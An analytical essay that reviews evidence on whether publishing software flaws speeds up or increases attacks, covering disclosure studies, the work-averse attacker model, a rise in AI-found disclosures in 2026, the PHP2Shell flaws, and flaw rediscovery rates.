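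Two earlier papers appear to use the same alerts, which date from 2006 and 2007. *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013), an earlier version of the study, found that immediate disclosure slightly reduced the total volume of attacks. *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, 2008) looked at companies that buy flaws from the people who find them, then privately tell the software's maker. Flaws bought this way were as likely as others to be attacked, but the attacks began later and set off fewer alerts. Only 345 of the 13,249 flaws in the 2008 paper were bought this way.

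| Analysis | What it compares | When attacks begin | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ransbotham and colleagues | Paid programmes with all other disclosure | Later with a paid programme | Lower with a paid programme |
| Ransbotham and Mitra (2013) | Immediate disclosure with other disclosure | Sooner with immediate disclosure | Slightly lower with immediate disclosure |
| Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) | Full disclosure with limited disclosure | Sooner with full disclosure | About the same |

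In all three studies, attacks begin sooner when the public hears about a flaw sooner. The studies disagree about the total number of attacks, and whether wider disclosure seems to raise or lower it depends on which flaws the researchers compare. Because the studies share most of their data, their agreement on timing doesn't amount to three independent confirmations. Their three different answers about totals also come from largely the same alerts, so none of those answers deserves much confidence.

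### Whether attacks come sooner

According to a seminar summary by Bhattacharya, Mitra and Ransbotham used separate models for how attacks spread from firm to firm, the chance that a firm suffers its first attack on a given day, and the total volume of attacks. Under full disclosure, attacks spread faster and eventually reached more firms, and a firm not yet attacked was more likely to be attacked on any given day. If the total volume was about the same, each attacked firm must have received fewer attacks on average.

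The effect was stronger when many other flaws became public around the same time. Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that attackers may choose busy periods, when security staff have too many flaws to deal with at once.

Attacks also ended sooner under full disclosure. Ransbotham and Mitra's explanation is that users protect themselves faster when everybody knows about a flaw, so attackers soon find that it no longer works and move on. For this reason, they don't treat their results as an argument against full disclosure. The explanation is plausible, but Ransbotham and Mitra infer it from attackers' behaviour and did not observe users installing protection. Attackers might also lose interest in a flaw because somebody has published a newer one.

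There are two reasons to doubt that full disclosure caused the earlier attacks. First, people don't choose at random which flaws to disclose fully. Ransbotham and colleagues point out that attackers are often the first to exploit a flaw that becomes public outside the paid programmes, and that security professionals learn of it from the attacks. If such flaws are more common under full disclosure, attacks on them would begin sooner whatever the finder did. Second, an intrusion detection system needs a description of an attack to detect it. If full disclosure helps security companies write that description sooner, the alerts will begin sooner even if the attacks don't.

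*Prioritization to Prediction*, a series of industry reports by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute, tests whether publication makes attacks come earlier and estimates by how many days. Kenna sells software that helps companies decide which flaws to fix first, partly by predicting which ones attackers will use. It commissioned the reports and supplied data, which Cyentia, a research firm, analysed. Kenna benefits commercially if readers believe that public exploit code is a serious danger and that they need help keeping track of it.

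The seventh volume, from 2021, covers almost 60,000 flaws published between 2017 and 2020. It combines patching records from nearly 500 organisations with records of attacks from several sources, including Fortinet, which makes network security devices. The previous volume found that exploitation happened an average of 47 days earlier when exploit code came out before the patch rather than after it. The seventh volume put the difference at 98 days.

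Each volume compares two curves of cumulative exploitation, one for flaws whose exploit code came before the patch and one for flaws whose patch came first. The curves keep moving apart, so the average distance between them grows with the length of time covered, which was 12 months after the patch in the earlier comparison and 24 in the later one. With 36 months of data, the analysts would probably have found an even larger shift. The larger number in the later volume therefore doesn't mean that attackers had become twice as quick to respond.

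Both curves also measure time from the release of the patch, so a late patch can make exploitation look earlier than it was. Suppose two flaws become public on the same day, and attackers start using both 90 days later. If one gets a patch after 10 days and the other after 60, exploitation begins 80 days after the first patch and 30 days after the second. On the curves, the second flaw seems to have been exploited 50 days earlier, although attackers started using both on the same day. When exploit code comes out before the patch, the patch is often late as well, so some of the 98 days may be due to the maker's delay rather than earlier attacks.

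Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute found that organisations took slightly longer to install patches when exploit code was available, an average of 63 days instead of 53 over the first year. The researchers had considered two ways in which early exploit code might help defenders and so make the shift harmless, one of which was that organisations would patch faster if they knew about the code. The result fits poorly with Ransbotham and Mitra's view that full disclosure speeds up protection, but the two studies are more than ten years apart, and companies can also protect themselves by blocking suspicious traffic, which doesn't show up in patching records.

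The other explanation was that early code lets security companies recognise attacks sooner, so detections come earlier but the attacks themselves don't. If so, detections should jump as soon as security devices have a pattern to look for. For 17% of flaws, somebody detected an attack on the first day a pattern was available. But less than 0.2% of all recorded attacks took place on such a day, and patterns generally arrived sooner when the patch came before the exploit code. Better detection therefore doesn't seem to explain much of the shift, at least in Kenna's data.

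They conclude from this that they have ruled out every other explanation, which goes too far. A researcher might publish exploit code before a patch exists because attackers are already using the flaw. Or the software may be popular and easy to attack, so researchers and attackers both write exploits for it quickly. Testing these possibilities would require comparing similar flaws that differ only in when the exploit code came out.

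Attackers can also react before a flaw becomes public. In 2011, the attackers who broke into the security company RSA sent their exploit file to 15 organisations in the two weeks before disclosure. Bilge and Dumitras describe this as an attempt to use the exploit as much as possible while it still worked. They add that some buyers of secret exploits pay in instalments and stop paying if a patch appears. The attackers seem to have hurried because they expected to lose their advantage, not because disclosure taught them anything. This is only an anecdote, but it resembles the case of a leading AI developer that speeds up because a publication is about to help its rivals.

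### What patches and ready-made code add

A patch closes a flaw but also shows attackers where to look for it. Arora and colleagues report that the first attack came an average of 40 days after publication for flaws without a patch, and 16 days for flaws published with one. They conclude that patches give attackers new information that helps them write exploits. In their model of attacks over time, attacks jump when a software maker publishes and patches a secret flaw on the same day, then gradually decline.

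The averages of 40 and 16 days are hard to reconcile with the rest of their data. In their recordings, no attack on an unpatched flaw came sooner than 95 days after the flaw became public. They also recorded for only about a week at a time, with gaps of up to about four months, so they must have missed many first attacks. Software makers may also be more likely to have a patch ready for widely used software, which attackers would target quickly anyway.

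It is even less clear how a patch affects attacks when the flaw is already public. The sign error mentioned above also affects the estimate that such a patch reduces attacks by 0.48 per honeypot per day. The corrected figure is close to zero, and the regression gives an increase of 0.17. This uncertainty isn't surprising, since a patch both gives attackers information and leaves them fewer computers to attack. A patch for a secret flaw also reveals that the flaw exists, so it could increase attacks more.

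Ready-made exploit code saves attackers more work than a patch does, because they don't have to write an exploit. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute found that about a third of the flaws that attackers used in Kenna's data had public exploit code. These flaws had nearly 15 times as much exploitation activity as those without public code, across six times as many organisations. Some flaws are so simple that an attacker doesn't need exploit code, which could distort the comparison. When the analysts looked only at flaws that let an attacker run programs on somebody else's computer, the 15-fold difference grew to nearly 30-fold.

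Selection surely explains some of this difference. People write exploits for flaws that are useful and affect a lot of computers, and attackers want the same flaws. We therefore can't use the figure of 15 to work out how many attacks would disappear if nobody published exploit code. But there is also evidence that attackers copy working exploits when they can get them. After the 18 zero-days were disclosed, the number of different malicious files that used them rose by a factor of between 183 and 85,000. Bilge and Dumitras considered whether attackers had merely repackaged the same files to avoid detection, but thought this couldn't explain so large an increase. They thought it more likely that other malware writers had reused exploits that had already worked in real attacks.

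A severity score, by contrast, indicates that a flaw matters but not how to use it. Kenna and Cyentia's analysts drew separate exploitation curves for flaws above different minimum scores, and the curves hardly differed. They took this to mean that attackers pay little attention to severity when they choose a flaw. But the groups overlap (a flaw that scores 9 out of 10 is in both the group for 3 and above and the group for 9 and above), which tends to make their curves similar. The curves also show only how quickly exploitation builds up, so severe flaws might still attract more attacks. Still, this limited evidence suggests that attackers respond more to instructions they can use (a knowledge effect) than to a warning that something is important (an attention effect).

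### When the date of an attack is wrong

To show that attacks came sooner, researchers need to know when they began, and the dates in public records are often wrong. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) of the Computer Incident Response Center Luxembourg collected open records on 3,758 flaws with some evidence of exploitation and traced every date to its source. Of the 3,756 exploitation dates they could establish, 2,401 (64%) were just the day a catalogue listed the flaw. Only 875 (23%) came from first-hand observations by honeypots and similar sensors.

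The KEV catalogue added 287 flaws on its first day, but attackers had not started using all of them that day. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy excluded days like this one and still found that, when evidence of exploitation appeared after disclosure, the median delay was 298 days. They also cite Google's security analysts, who tracked 138 flaws disclosed and exploited in 2023 and estimated that exploitation took five days on average. The two teams studied different sets of flaws, but much of the gap probably comes from what each accepted as the date of an attack.

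Another error matters even more for measuring the effect of publishing exploit code. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's first measurement, in late October 2026, 2,225 of 5,620 exploitation dates (40%) were the dates on which somebody had published an exploit in Exploit-DB, a public archive. The program that collected the entries had labelled them as attacks. Once Bonhomme and Dulaunoy corrected the labels, the number of flaws that attackers had apparently exploited before disclosure fell from 458 to 86.

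A study of exploit code that used the uncorrected data would have found that attacks begin the moment the code comes out, because the data counted the code's release as an attack. A smaller error in another catalogue also made attacks look earlier. It gave the exact time of publication as the listing date for 375 flaws. Taken at face value, those dates more than doubled the number of flaws that seemed to have been exploited before disclosure, most of them by a fraction of a second. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found these mistakes only because they had kept the source of every date, which readers can't check from published averages.

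These errors don't affect Mitra and Ransbotham's study, which takes its dates from alerts that the firms' own systems raised at the time. It is therefore the best evidence that wider disclosure makes attacks come earlier, despite doubts about which flaws people choose to disclose fully. Kenna's attack records come from a mixture of sources, so its figures are harder to judge. Nobody has a trustworthy estimate of how many days earlier the attacks come, since the figures of 47 and 98 depend on how long the analysts watched and when the patch appeared. The evidence on the total number of attacks is weaker still. Disclosure can clearly multiply attacks on a flaw that hardly anyone was exploiting, but for ordinary flaws the studies conflict on whether telling everyone at once leads to more attacks or fewer.

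## Why most published flaws are never attacked

Attackers leave most published flaws alone. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) combined two catalogues of exploited flaws and found 5,718 CVEs with evidence of attacks. The public list held 397,187 CVEs at the time, so the catalogues show attacks on about 1.4% of them. Some attacks go undetected, but even if the true share were five times as high, attackers would have left more than 90% of published flaws alone.

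If attackers are short of time, or already have exploits that work well enough, one more disclosure may only lead them to swap one flaw for another, or may change nothing. Every disclosure would help them if they were instead short of flaws to exploit. Arora and colleagues' attack equation deals with one flaw at a time, so it leaves out how attackers divide their effort among flaws.

### The work-averse attacker

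Allodi and Massacci (2015), in *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, argued that attackers have limited resources and so must choose between writing a new exploit and keeping an old one. The argument applies mainly to mass attackers, who want to take over many computers and don't much care which. They need very few exploits to do this. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) reports that exploit kits, the packages of ready-made attacks that criminals trade, drove millions of attacks with three or four exploits each.

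An attacker who already has a working exploit gains from a new flaw only if it opens up machines that the old exploit can't reach. For an attacker who is considering just one more exploit, the profit formula of Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, implies that those machines are worth

**extra revenue = r × M / (p + d)**

where M is the number of additional machines, r is the monthly revenue from each, p is the rate at which owners patch them and d is the rate at which the attacker discounts future income. The exploit is worth writing if this exceeds the cost of writing it.

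Suppose a new flaw lets an attacker break into 10,000 more machines worth $1 a month each, owners patch 15% of them a month, and the attacker discounts future income by 5% a month. The flaw is then worth $50,000 to the attacker, who will write an exploit that costs $20,000 but not one that costs $80,000. If the attacker can already break into the affected version of the program, the new flaw adds no machines and is worth nothing, however severe it is.

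Allodi and his colleagues tested the theory on up to three years of Symantec's records from more than a million computers. They compared about 2.3 million pairs of successive attacks to see whether the later attack used the same flaw as the earlier one. As the theory predicts, mass attackers generally used one exploit per software version and preferred flaws that were easy to exploit. They also kept their exploits for a long time, and in about 20% of cases, attacks 1,000 days apart used the same one.

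The main exception was a pair of flaws in Internet Explorer 7. Attackers used both, although either would have been enough. The exploit code for one was a rearranged copy of the code for the other, so the second exploit took almost no work to write.

Allodi and colleagues conclude from these results that publishing further minor flaws in the same software version carries limited risk. But they acknowledge that the pattern might instead exist because only a few people can write good exploits and those people are busy. A free exploit could help attackers a lot if they are waiting for someone skilled to write one, but it changes little if they are satisfied with what they have. Allodi and colleagues think the busy-experts explanation fits poorly with the competitive black market in exploits, though they can't rule it out. Their theory also doesn't cover attackers who target a particular organisation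 and may need whichever flaw that organisation has.

### Project Glasswing and a sudden rise in disclosures

In 2026, AI tools greatly increased the number of flaws that defenders found. If attackers are short of flaws, attacks should have risen too.

On April 7, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could defend their own software and open-source software. Independent researchers and attackers didn't get access. The general-purpose model can find software flaws and write exploits for them with little human help. In one academic test on 898 real flaws, it produced working exploits for 157, compared with 120 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

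Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, studied 13 of the firms: the 12 launch partners (including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Anthropic itself) and IBM, which joined in May. Mosk compared them mainly with 267 Chinese firms, because Anthropic's terms bar those firms from all its models. The study measured how much more disclosures grew at the Glasswing firms than at the Chinese firms between October 2025 and September 2026. Anything that raised disclosures equally in both groups, such as a general improvement in AI tools, would cancel out.

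Disclosures by the Glasswing firms more than doubled relative to the Chinese firms. Before the launch, the average Glasswing firm disclosed 29 flaws a month, and access to the model added about 36. The number of high-impact flaws also rose about two and a half times. Much of the increase came from the firms' own security teams, whose credited finds rose from about 4 per firm per month to 32.

Anthropic didn't choose the firms at random, so their disclosures might have risen faster than the Chinese firms' anyway. Mosk found no clear divergence between the two groups in the months before the chosen firms got access, and no effect when testing a false launch date a year earlier. Leaving out any single firm also made little difference. The size of the effect is less certain. Compared with 26 large firms from outside China, disclosures rose by only about 40%, though that comparison ends in May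 2026 because some of the 26 may have gained access in June. The Glasswing firms could also use the publicly available Claude Opus 4.6 from February. After Mosk allowed for this, the estimated effect of Mythos Preview fell from about 120% to about 63%.

Chinese firms also disclose flaws under different rules. They have to report them to a government ministry within two days, and the law restricts what anyone can tell foreign organisations. If China had tightened these rules in April, its firms would have published less, which would have made the Glasswing firms look better by comparison. Chinese firms published more of their own flaws after the launch (62 a month, up from 46), although outsiders can't tell whether the authorities held others back.

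### What attackers did with the additional flaws

Mosk counted a flaw as exploited if one of the catalogues had evidence of an attack within a fixed time after publication. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Share of Glasswing firms' flaws | Change relative to Chinese firms | Change relative to 26 large non-Chinese firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploited within one month | Down 0.92 from 1.42% | Down 0.61 from 1.64% (may be chance) |
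| Exploited within three months | Down 0.78 from 1.73% (may be chance) | Down 1.24 from 1.89% |
| Already exploited when published | Down 0.85 from 1.20% | Down 0.87 from 1.42% |

The Chinese firms are a poor comparison group for attacks. Evidence that attackers have used a flaw in a Chinese product typically appears 175 days after publication, so a window of one or three months misses most of it. In the months Mosk compared, attackers exploited only eight flaws in the Chinese firms' products within three months of publication, against 59 in the Glasswing firms' products. Mosk therefore also used the 26 non-Chinese firms. For the same reason, the fall of 0.92 points is better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size. Mosk calls the decline suggestive rather than established.

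The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit can fall even if the number they exploit stays the same. Before the launch, the 13 firms together disclosed about 380 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of those within three months, or 1.7%. If disclosures rise by two thirds and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share drops to 1.0%. This is roughly what happened, and the number of exploited flaws did not change detectably relative to the non-Chinese firms.

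Mosk correctly concludes that there is no evidence that attackers used the additional flaws, but the study would have struggled to find any. Most of the exploited flaws in these data were zero-days, and a flaw that a company finds by scanning its own code will rarely be one. The relevant measure is therefore the share of flaws that attackers start using only after publication, which was about 0.5% before the launch. At that rate, the 250 or so additional flaws a month would have led to about one more exploited flaw a month. The comparison with non-Chinese firms covers only two months after the launch, so it could easily miss an increase that small. Taken at face value, Mosk's estimate for these later attacks is compatible with anything from a fall of nearly four fifths to almost a tripling.

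Two other results do suggest that attackers passed over flaws they could have used. The number of Glasswing flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. The additional flaws also had about the same scores as earlier ones in a widely used system that predicts how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw. Neither result is conclusive, because public exploit code doesn't always work against real targets, and early scores depend largely on the type of flaw.

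The study also can't isolate the effect of publication, because software makers usually publish a flaw together with a patch. Mosk effectively compares a world in which companies found, fixed and published these flaws with one in which nobody found them. Publishing the same flaws without patches might have had much worse results.

### The wider count for 2026

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers all software makers. New CVEs rose 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while new KEVs rose only 10%, to 495. About 200 flaws were exploited within 31 days of publication, close to Garrity's figures of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. If early exploitation had also risen 45%, the figure would have been around 280.

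Garrity also collected 1,061 flaws that people had found with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is close to the rate for all flaws in that half-year. Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings, but only 126 had become published CVEs, and attackers had exploited one. Mosk's numbers are much larger because Mosk counted everything the Glasswing firms disclosed, while Garrity counted flaws credited to Anthropic.

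Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on exploited flaws and so, like Kenna, has a commercial interest in the results. VulnCheck also maintains the larger of Mosk's two catalogues, so any gaps in its coverage would affect both studies. Attackers often start using a flaw months or years after publication, so both studies may have been done too early to show the full effect of the increase.

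Publication may also have become more useful to attackers even though the figure stayed steady at about 200. VulnCheck's full report, *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), shows that for 75 of the 495 KEVs, the first evidence of exploitation came between one and 31 days after publication. The same category has 80 of 884 flaws in another set of figures in the report, which appears to cover all of 2025 because it reproduces the 2025 percentage that Garrity gives elsewhere. If this reading is right, attackers began exploiting new flaws within a month of publication nearly twice as often in early 2026 as in 2025, while fewer flaws were already under attack when published, which would keep the total roughly flat.

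### When exploits get cheaper

AI can also make it cheaper to turn a notice about a flaw into an attack. In the invented example above, an exploit wasn't worth writing at $80,000, but it would be if AI cut the cost to $20,000. Allodi and colleagues note that as the cost approaches zero, their model allows for an attacker who will use any flaw. The bottleneck may not last, because it depends on exploits being expensive to write.

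The most quoted sign that attackers are getting faster comes from Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates that the mean time to exploit a flaw has dropped to −7 days. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives 2025 as the year for that estimate and reports earlier figures of 63 days for 2018 and −1 for 2024.

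The mean time to exploit is the average time between the release of a patch and the first exploitation of the flaw. It's negative when exploitation starts, on average, before the patch is released. The mean can fall without anyone reacting faster to publications. If attackers start exploiting three flaws 60 days before the patch, 10 days after it and 29 days after it, the mean is −7 days. It's negative only because of the first attacker, who didn't learn of the flaw from the patch. If that attacker had started 90 days before the patch, the mean would drop to −17 days, even though the other two took just as long.

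The average also includes only flaws that attackers used, so it doesn't measure how many they ignored. The metrics in *M-Trends* (Mandiant, 2026) come from Mandiant's own investigations of targeted attacks during 2025, so they predate Project Glasswing and leave out most of the mass attackers that the work-averse theory describes.

Garrity's figures are closer to what we want because they measure time from publication. The median time from a flaw's publication to evidence of its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Some of this drop may be due to the larger number of new flaws. If more of the flaws in circulation are recent, more of the exploited ones will be recent too, and the median will fall even if attackers work at the same speed. But together with the apparent rise in attacks within a month of publication, the drop is a reason to doubt that the bottleneck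 is as tight as it was.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of websites, drew about as much attention as software flaws can. AI tools had helped find them, and the press called them "PHP2Shell". *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching around the world.

Attackers first tried to exploit the flaws on October 17, four days before the patches came out, and mass activity began soon after the patches, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. By October 22, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had worked. Germany's cybersecurity agency found the flaws harder to exploit than expected, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’,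 BSI says*.

The attempts failed largely because attackers lacked a working exploit. In the second week, the security commentator Sanabria wrote that none of the publicly available exploits seemed to work, and that two security companies had apparently built working ones but hadn't released them. So publication drew huge attention to the flaw but added almost nothing to what most attackers knew. Trying a broken exploit on millions of machines takes very little effort, so the number of attempts is a poor guide to the danger.

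Few confirmed break-ins followed. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, reported on October 29 that the security company GreyNoise had seen at least six successful exploitations. Another company, Dream, described a campaign by a suspected Chinese group that had broken into 24 firewalls (devices that filter network traffic), mostly on October 23 and 24. The group had apparently developed its own exploit for that make of firewall. Dream also found signs that the group had used AI models, including DeepSeek and Kimi.

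The group started with about 19,000 firewalls it could find on the internet and narrowed them down to 240 targets. It broke into 24, but in 22 of those it only made sure that it could get back in. It concentrated on the other two, which seemed to belong to an organisation linked to the US government. Even a capable group with access to two dozen networks had the time or interest to pursue only a couple of them. But if it started when the patches came out, it took only two or three days to produce a tailored exploit.

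In November, Arghire (2026) reported a related flaw in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell’s Attack Path*. By December 3, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. We can't tell from this case, because the alarm also made people patch quickly or take their systems offline, which might have prevented some attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

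### Whether AI researchers have spare capacity

A disclosure seems to matter most when it stands out from others, is easy to use, and reaches people who can act on it. The PHP flaws stood out more than almost any others, but few attackers could use them. The second Internet Explorer exploit was so easy to use that attackers adopted it even though they hardly needed it. Most of the additional flaws in 2026 didn't stand out and gave mass attackers little they didn't already have.

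People who are already busy can still respond to new information by changing what they work on. Mosk found this among outside researchers, who look for flaws in other companies' software and often earn a reward for each one. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. They were as likely as before to report something in a given month. The decline may partly continue an earlier trend, but these researchers seem to have moved their effort rather than added to it or given up.

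AI researchers may be in a similar position if computing power limits them more than ideas do. Suppose a company has chips for 20 large experiments a month and 100 ideas worth testing. It will test a published idea only if the idea looks better than the weakest of the 20 already planned. If the new idea makes training 3% more efficient, and the experiment it displaced would have gained 2%, the company is ahead by about 1%. AI agents that propose experiments and write code would lengthen the list of ideas without adding chips, so another idea would be worth even less. Information that saves experiments would become more valuable. For example, a detailed report that an approach fails could let every company that had planned to try it run a different experiment instead.

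Unlike mass attackers, though, AI developers always have a use for another method. A second improvement in training usually adds to the first, while a second way into the same computer is worth nothing to an attacker. Limited computing power can therefore slow the use of a published method without removing the reason to use it, especially if the method gets more out of each chip, as Jaffe and Sherburn's change to their Researcher might. AI companies rarely reveal how many good experiments they leave untried for lack of chips, so it's hard to tell how much competition for chips a new idea would face.

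The readers with the most spare capacity are probably organisations that have plenty of chips but use them for something else, such as serving customers. Learning that automated AI research matters could be enough to make them move chips to it. But a leading developer that already uses all its research chips for automated AI research would have to find something in the article better than what it had planned to do next.

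## The argument that insiders already know

The claim that dishonest people learn nothing from publication is much older than software. Around the time of the Great Exhibition of 1851, the American locksmith A. C. Hobbs picked locks by Bramah and Chubb, two of England's most respected makers. Some people worried that discussing the locks' weaknesses would teach burglars how to pick them. Hobbs and Dodd replied in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853) that rogues "know already much more than we can teach them". They compared the worry to an earlier one, that articles on how London's milk was adulterated would teach milkmen to do it. The articles informed only the customers, because the milkmen already knew how.

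According to the preface, George Dodd compiled the book, Charles Tomlinson revised it and Hobbs corrected the proofs, though Hobbs usually gets the credit for this passage. Hobbs had introduced new locks, so he stood to gain if the public lost faith in the old ones.

The argument assumes that everyone able to misuse the information already has it, so publication teaches them nothing and only the uninformed public gains. As a fallback, Hobbs and Dodd also argued that the good would far outweigh any harm. Someone could accept this separate claim while thinking that burglars had plenty to learn.

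A rival treatise, Price's *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys*, disputed the premise. Price pointed out that the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had explained how to pick these locks nearly twenty years earlier, yet "very few people did know" about it. In Price's view, Hobbs had taught the method to every lock-picker in England with "the requisite tools and fingers". If Price was right, the information had been public for years but had reached hardly anyone who could use it.

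Tools and manual skill also mattered. Hobbs needed sixteen days to open the Bramah lock. In a later edition of the treatise, a representative of Bramah's firm described a man who had kept one of its locks for twelve months and spent his evenings trying to pick it, without success, though the firm had an obvious interest in telling this story. Neither side had data on how much burglars knew, but some data of this kind exist for software flaws.

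### How often two people find the same flaw

If capable attackers already know about most flaws, people who search independently should often find the same ones. The rediscovery rate measures how often a second party independently finds the same flaw within a given time.

In 2004, the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that software contains so many flaws that two people are unlikely to find the same one. On this view, honest researchers who publish flaws mostly alert attackers to ones they would never have found, which is the reverse of the argument about locks. In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment (2005) tested this on the 182 flaws for which Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 credited a finder. Ozment read the finders' reports and emailed them to check whether they had worked independently. For 14 of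 the flaws, or 7.7%, at least two people had sent separate reports before Microsoft released a patch. The reports came about six days apart for one flaw and more than two years apart for another.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found a higher rate in a larger sample. The researchers collected 2,679 mostly severe flaws in four pieces of open-source software and counted those that two or more parties had reported. The overall rate was 12.7%, with 3.5% for OpenSSL, 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. An earlier version of the paper had put the Chrome and Firefox rates about three percentage points higher, partly because it counted repeat reports of the same flaw from Google's automated testing system as rediscoveries.

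*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, gives the lowest well-known figure. It draws on 207 flaws that a private research group had collected over 14 years. According to Herr and colleagues' summary, about 5.8% of these flaws became public within a year because someone else discovered them, and less than 1% did within 90 days.

| Study | Flaws | What counts as rediscovery | Rate |
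| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ozment | 182 flaws in Microsoft products | A second person reports the flaw before the patch | 7.7% |
| Herr and colleagues | 2,679 flaws in four open-source projects | A second party reports the flaw before it becomes public | 12.7% |
| Ablon and Bogart | 207 flaws in a private collection | Someone else finds the flaw and it becomes public within a year | 5.8% |

The gap is widest over short periods. Within three months, a second party had reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android ones, at least ten times RAND's figure. Much of the gap probably comes from the kind of flaw in each sample. The private group chose flaws for use in real operations, which are likely to be harder to find than those people report to Google for a reward. Rewards also attract more people to search the same code. RAND's measure also leaves out anyone who found a flaw and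 kept quiet, which is one of the objections in Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*. Critics of government secrecy worry most about a foreign intelligence agency finding the same flaw, and such an agency wouldn't announce it.

All three figures probably underestimate how many flaws have a second finder. Once a flaw is public, people have little reason to report it again, so the count stops there. Record-keeping is also poor. For example, OpenSSL's own records credit only one of Heartbleed's two finders. Less severe flaws seem to have more finders. Bugcrowd, which runs reward programmes, gave Herr and colleagues a rate of 16.9% for its most severe category and 28.1% for the next.

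Even a rate of 28% would leave most flaws with one known finder, and a high rate wouldn't show that insiders already know. The rate measures how often at least one other party found the same flaw, but the argument about insiders holds only if nearly all capable parties found it. Suppose ten teams search the same program, and each independently has a 1.3% chance of finding a particular flaw. The chance that at least one of them finds it is about 12%, close to the rate that Herr and colleagues measured, yet any given team almost certainly doesn't know about it.

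Herr and colleagues mention one case that revealed part of a government's actual stock of vulnerabilities. A group called the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools belonging to the US National Security Agency. The tools used five serious flaws, only one of which had previously turned up in other people's attacks. Five flaws are far too few to estimate a rate, but the case is hard to reconcile with the idea that capable attackers all know the same things.

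### Attacks that begin before disclosure

Attackers who exploit a flaw before its publication must already know about it. According to Garrity, 28.93% of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs) in 2025 showed evidence of exploitation on or before the day of publication, as did 23.43% in the first half of 2026. These percentages cover only flaws known to have been exploited, so they don't show that attackers already know about roughly a quarter of all flaws when they become public.

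But the percentages cover only flaws that attackers used at some point. In the first half of 2026, 23.43% of the 495 KEVs is 116 flaws, equivalent to about 0.3% of the number of CVEs published in those six months. This is a minimum, since attackers surely knew of other flaws that they didn't use, or used without anyone noticing, but it is far below "most".

The KEV figures don't support the premise well, even for the flaws that attackers cared about. For more than three quarters of these flaws, the first evidence of exploitation came after publication. Some of those attacks will have started before anyone noticed them. But the 23.43% includes flaws first exploited on the day of publication, perhaps by someone who had just read about them. And when one group exploits a flaw early, other attackers may still know nothing about it, as was true of most of the zero-days that Bilge and Dumitras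 found.

GreyNoise, which runs sensors across the internet, reports a less direct sign of early knowledge in *Ten Days Before Zero* (2026). Over 103 days, its sensors recorded 104 surges of traffic aimed at the products of 18 makers of network equipment. In 68 cases, the maker of the targeted equipment later published a flaw, after a median of 11 days. Eight surges targeted Cisco equipment before one very serious Cisco flaw became public, and the first came 39 days ahead.

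GreyNoise matched each surge to a later flaw only by the maker's name. A surge against Cisco's products therefore counts as a warning of the next Cisco flaw, even if the people behind it were trying something else. Large makers publish flaws often, so a new one would soon follow even a randomly timed surge. If a maker published flaws at random, one every 16 days on average, the median wait for the next flaw from any given day would be 11 days.

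GreyNoise says that statistical testing has ruled out coincidence. If so, some surges are probably connected to the disclosures that follow, but the attackers needn't have known about the new flaw. They might have been probing for older flaws in the same equipment and drawn the maker's attention to it, or word of a coming patch might have leaked. The other 36 surges had no matching flaw. GreyNoise sells this kind of information to companies that want early warning of attacks. The finding is a reason for a company to watch its network more closely after a surge, but it is weak evidence of how many attackers already know about a given flaw.

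### Rediscovery with AI tools

The rediscovery studies from 2005 and 2017 describe people searching mostly by hand or with automated tests. The first reason Ozment gave for why two people might find the same flaw was that they use similar tools. In 2026, many people were using the same few AI models.

Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, noticed the effect early in the year. In a message quoted by Willison (2026), Willy Tarreau wrote that the kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day. Most of the new reports were correct, and duplicates arrived every day, "something that never happened before". Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), another kernel maintainer, described different groups reporting the same flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix. In May, according to iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers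 premature Linux LPE disclosure*, a second discovery led to early disclosure of a flaw that others were still keeping secret.

The Linux kernel project has since changed its rules, and its documentation now tells anyone who finds a flaw with AI to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such flaws at once, often on the same day. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called such flaws "pretty much by definition not secret", Tom's Hardware reported. The policy extends the old argument about what burglars already know to anyone with access to a good model.

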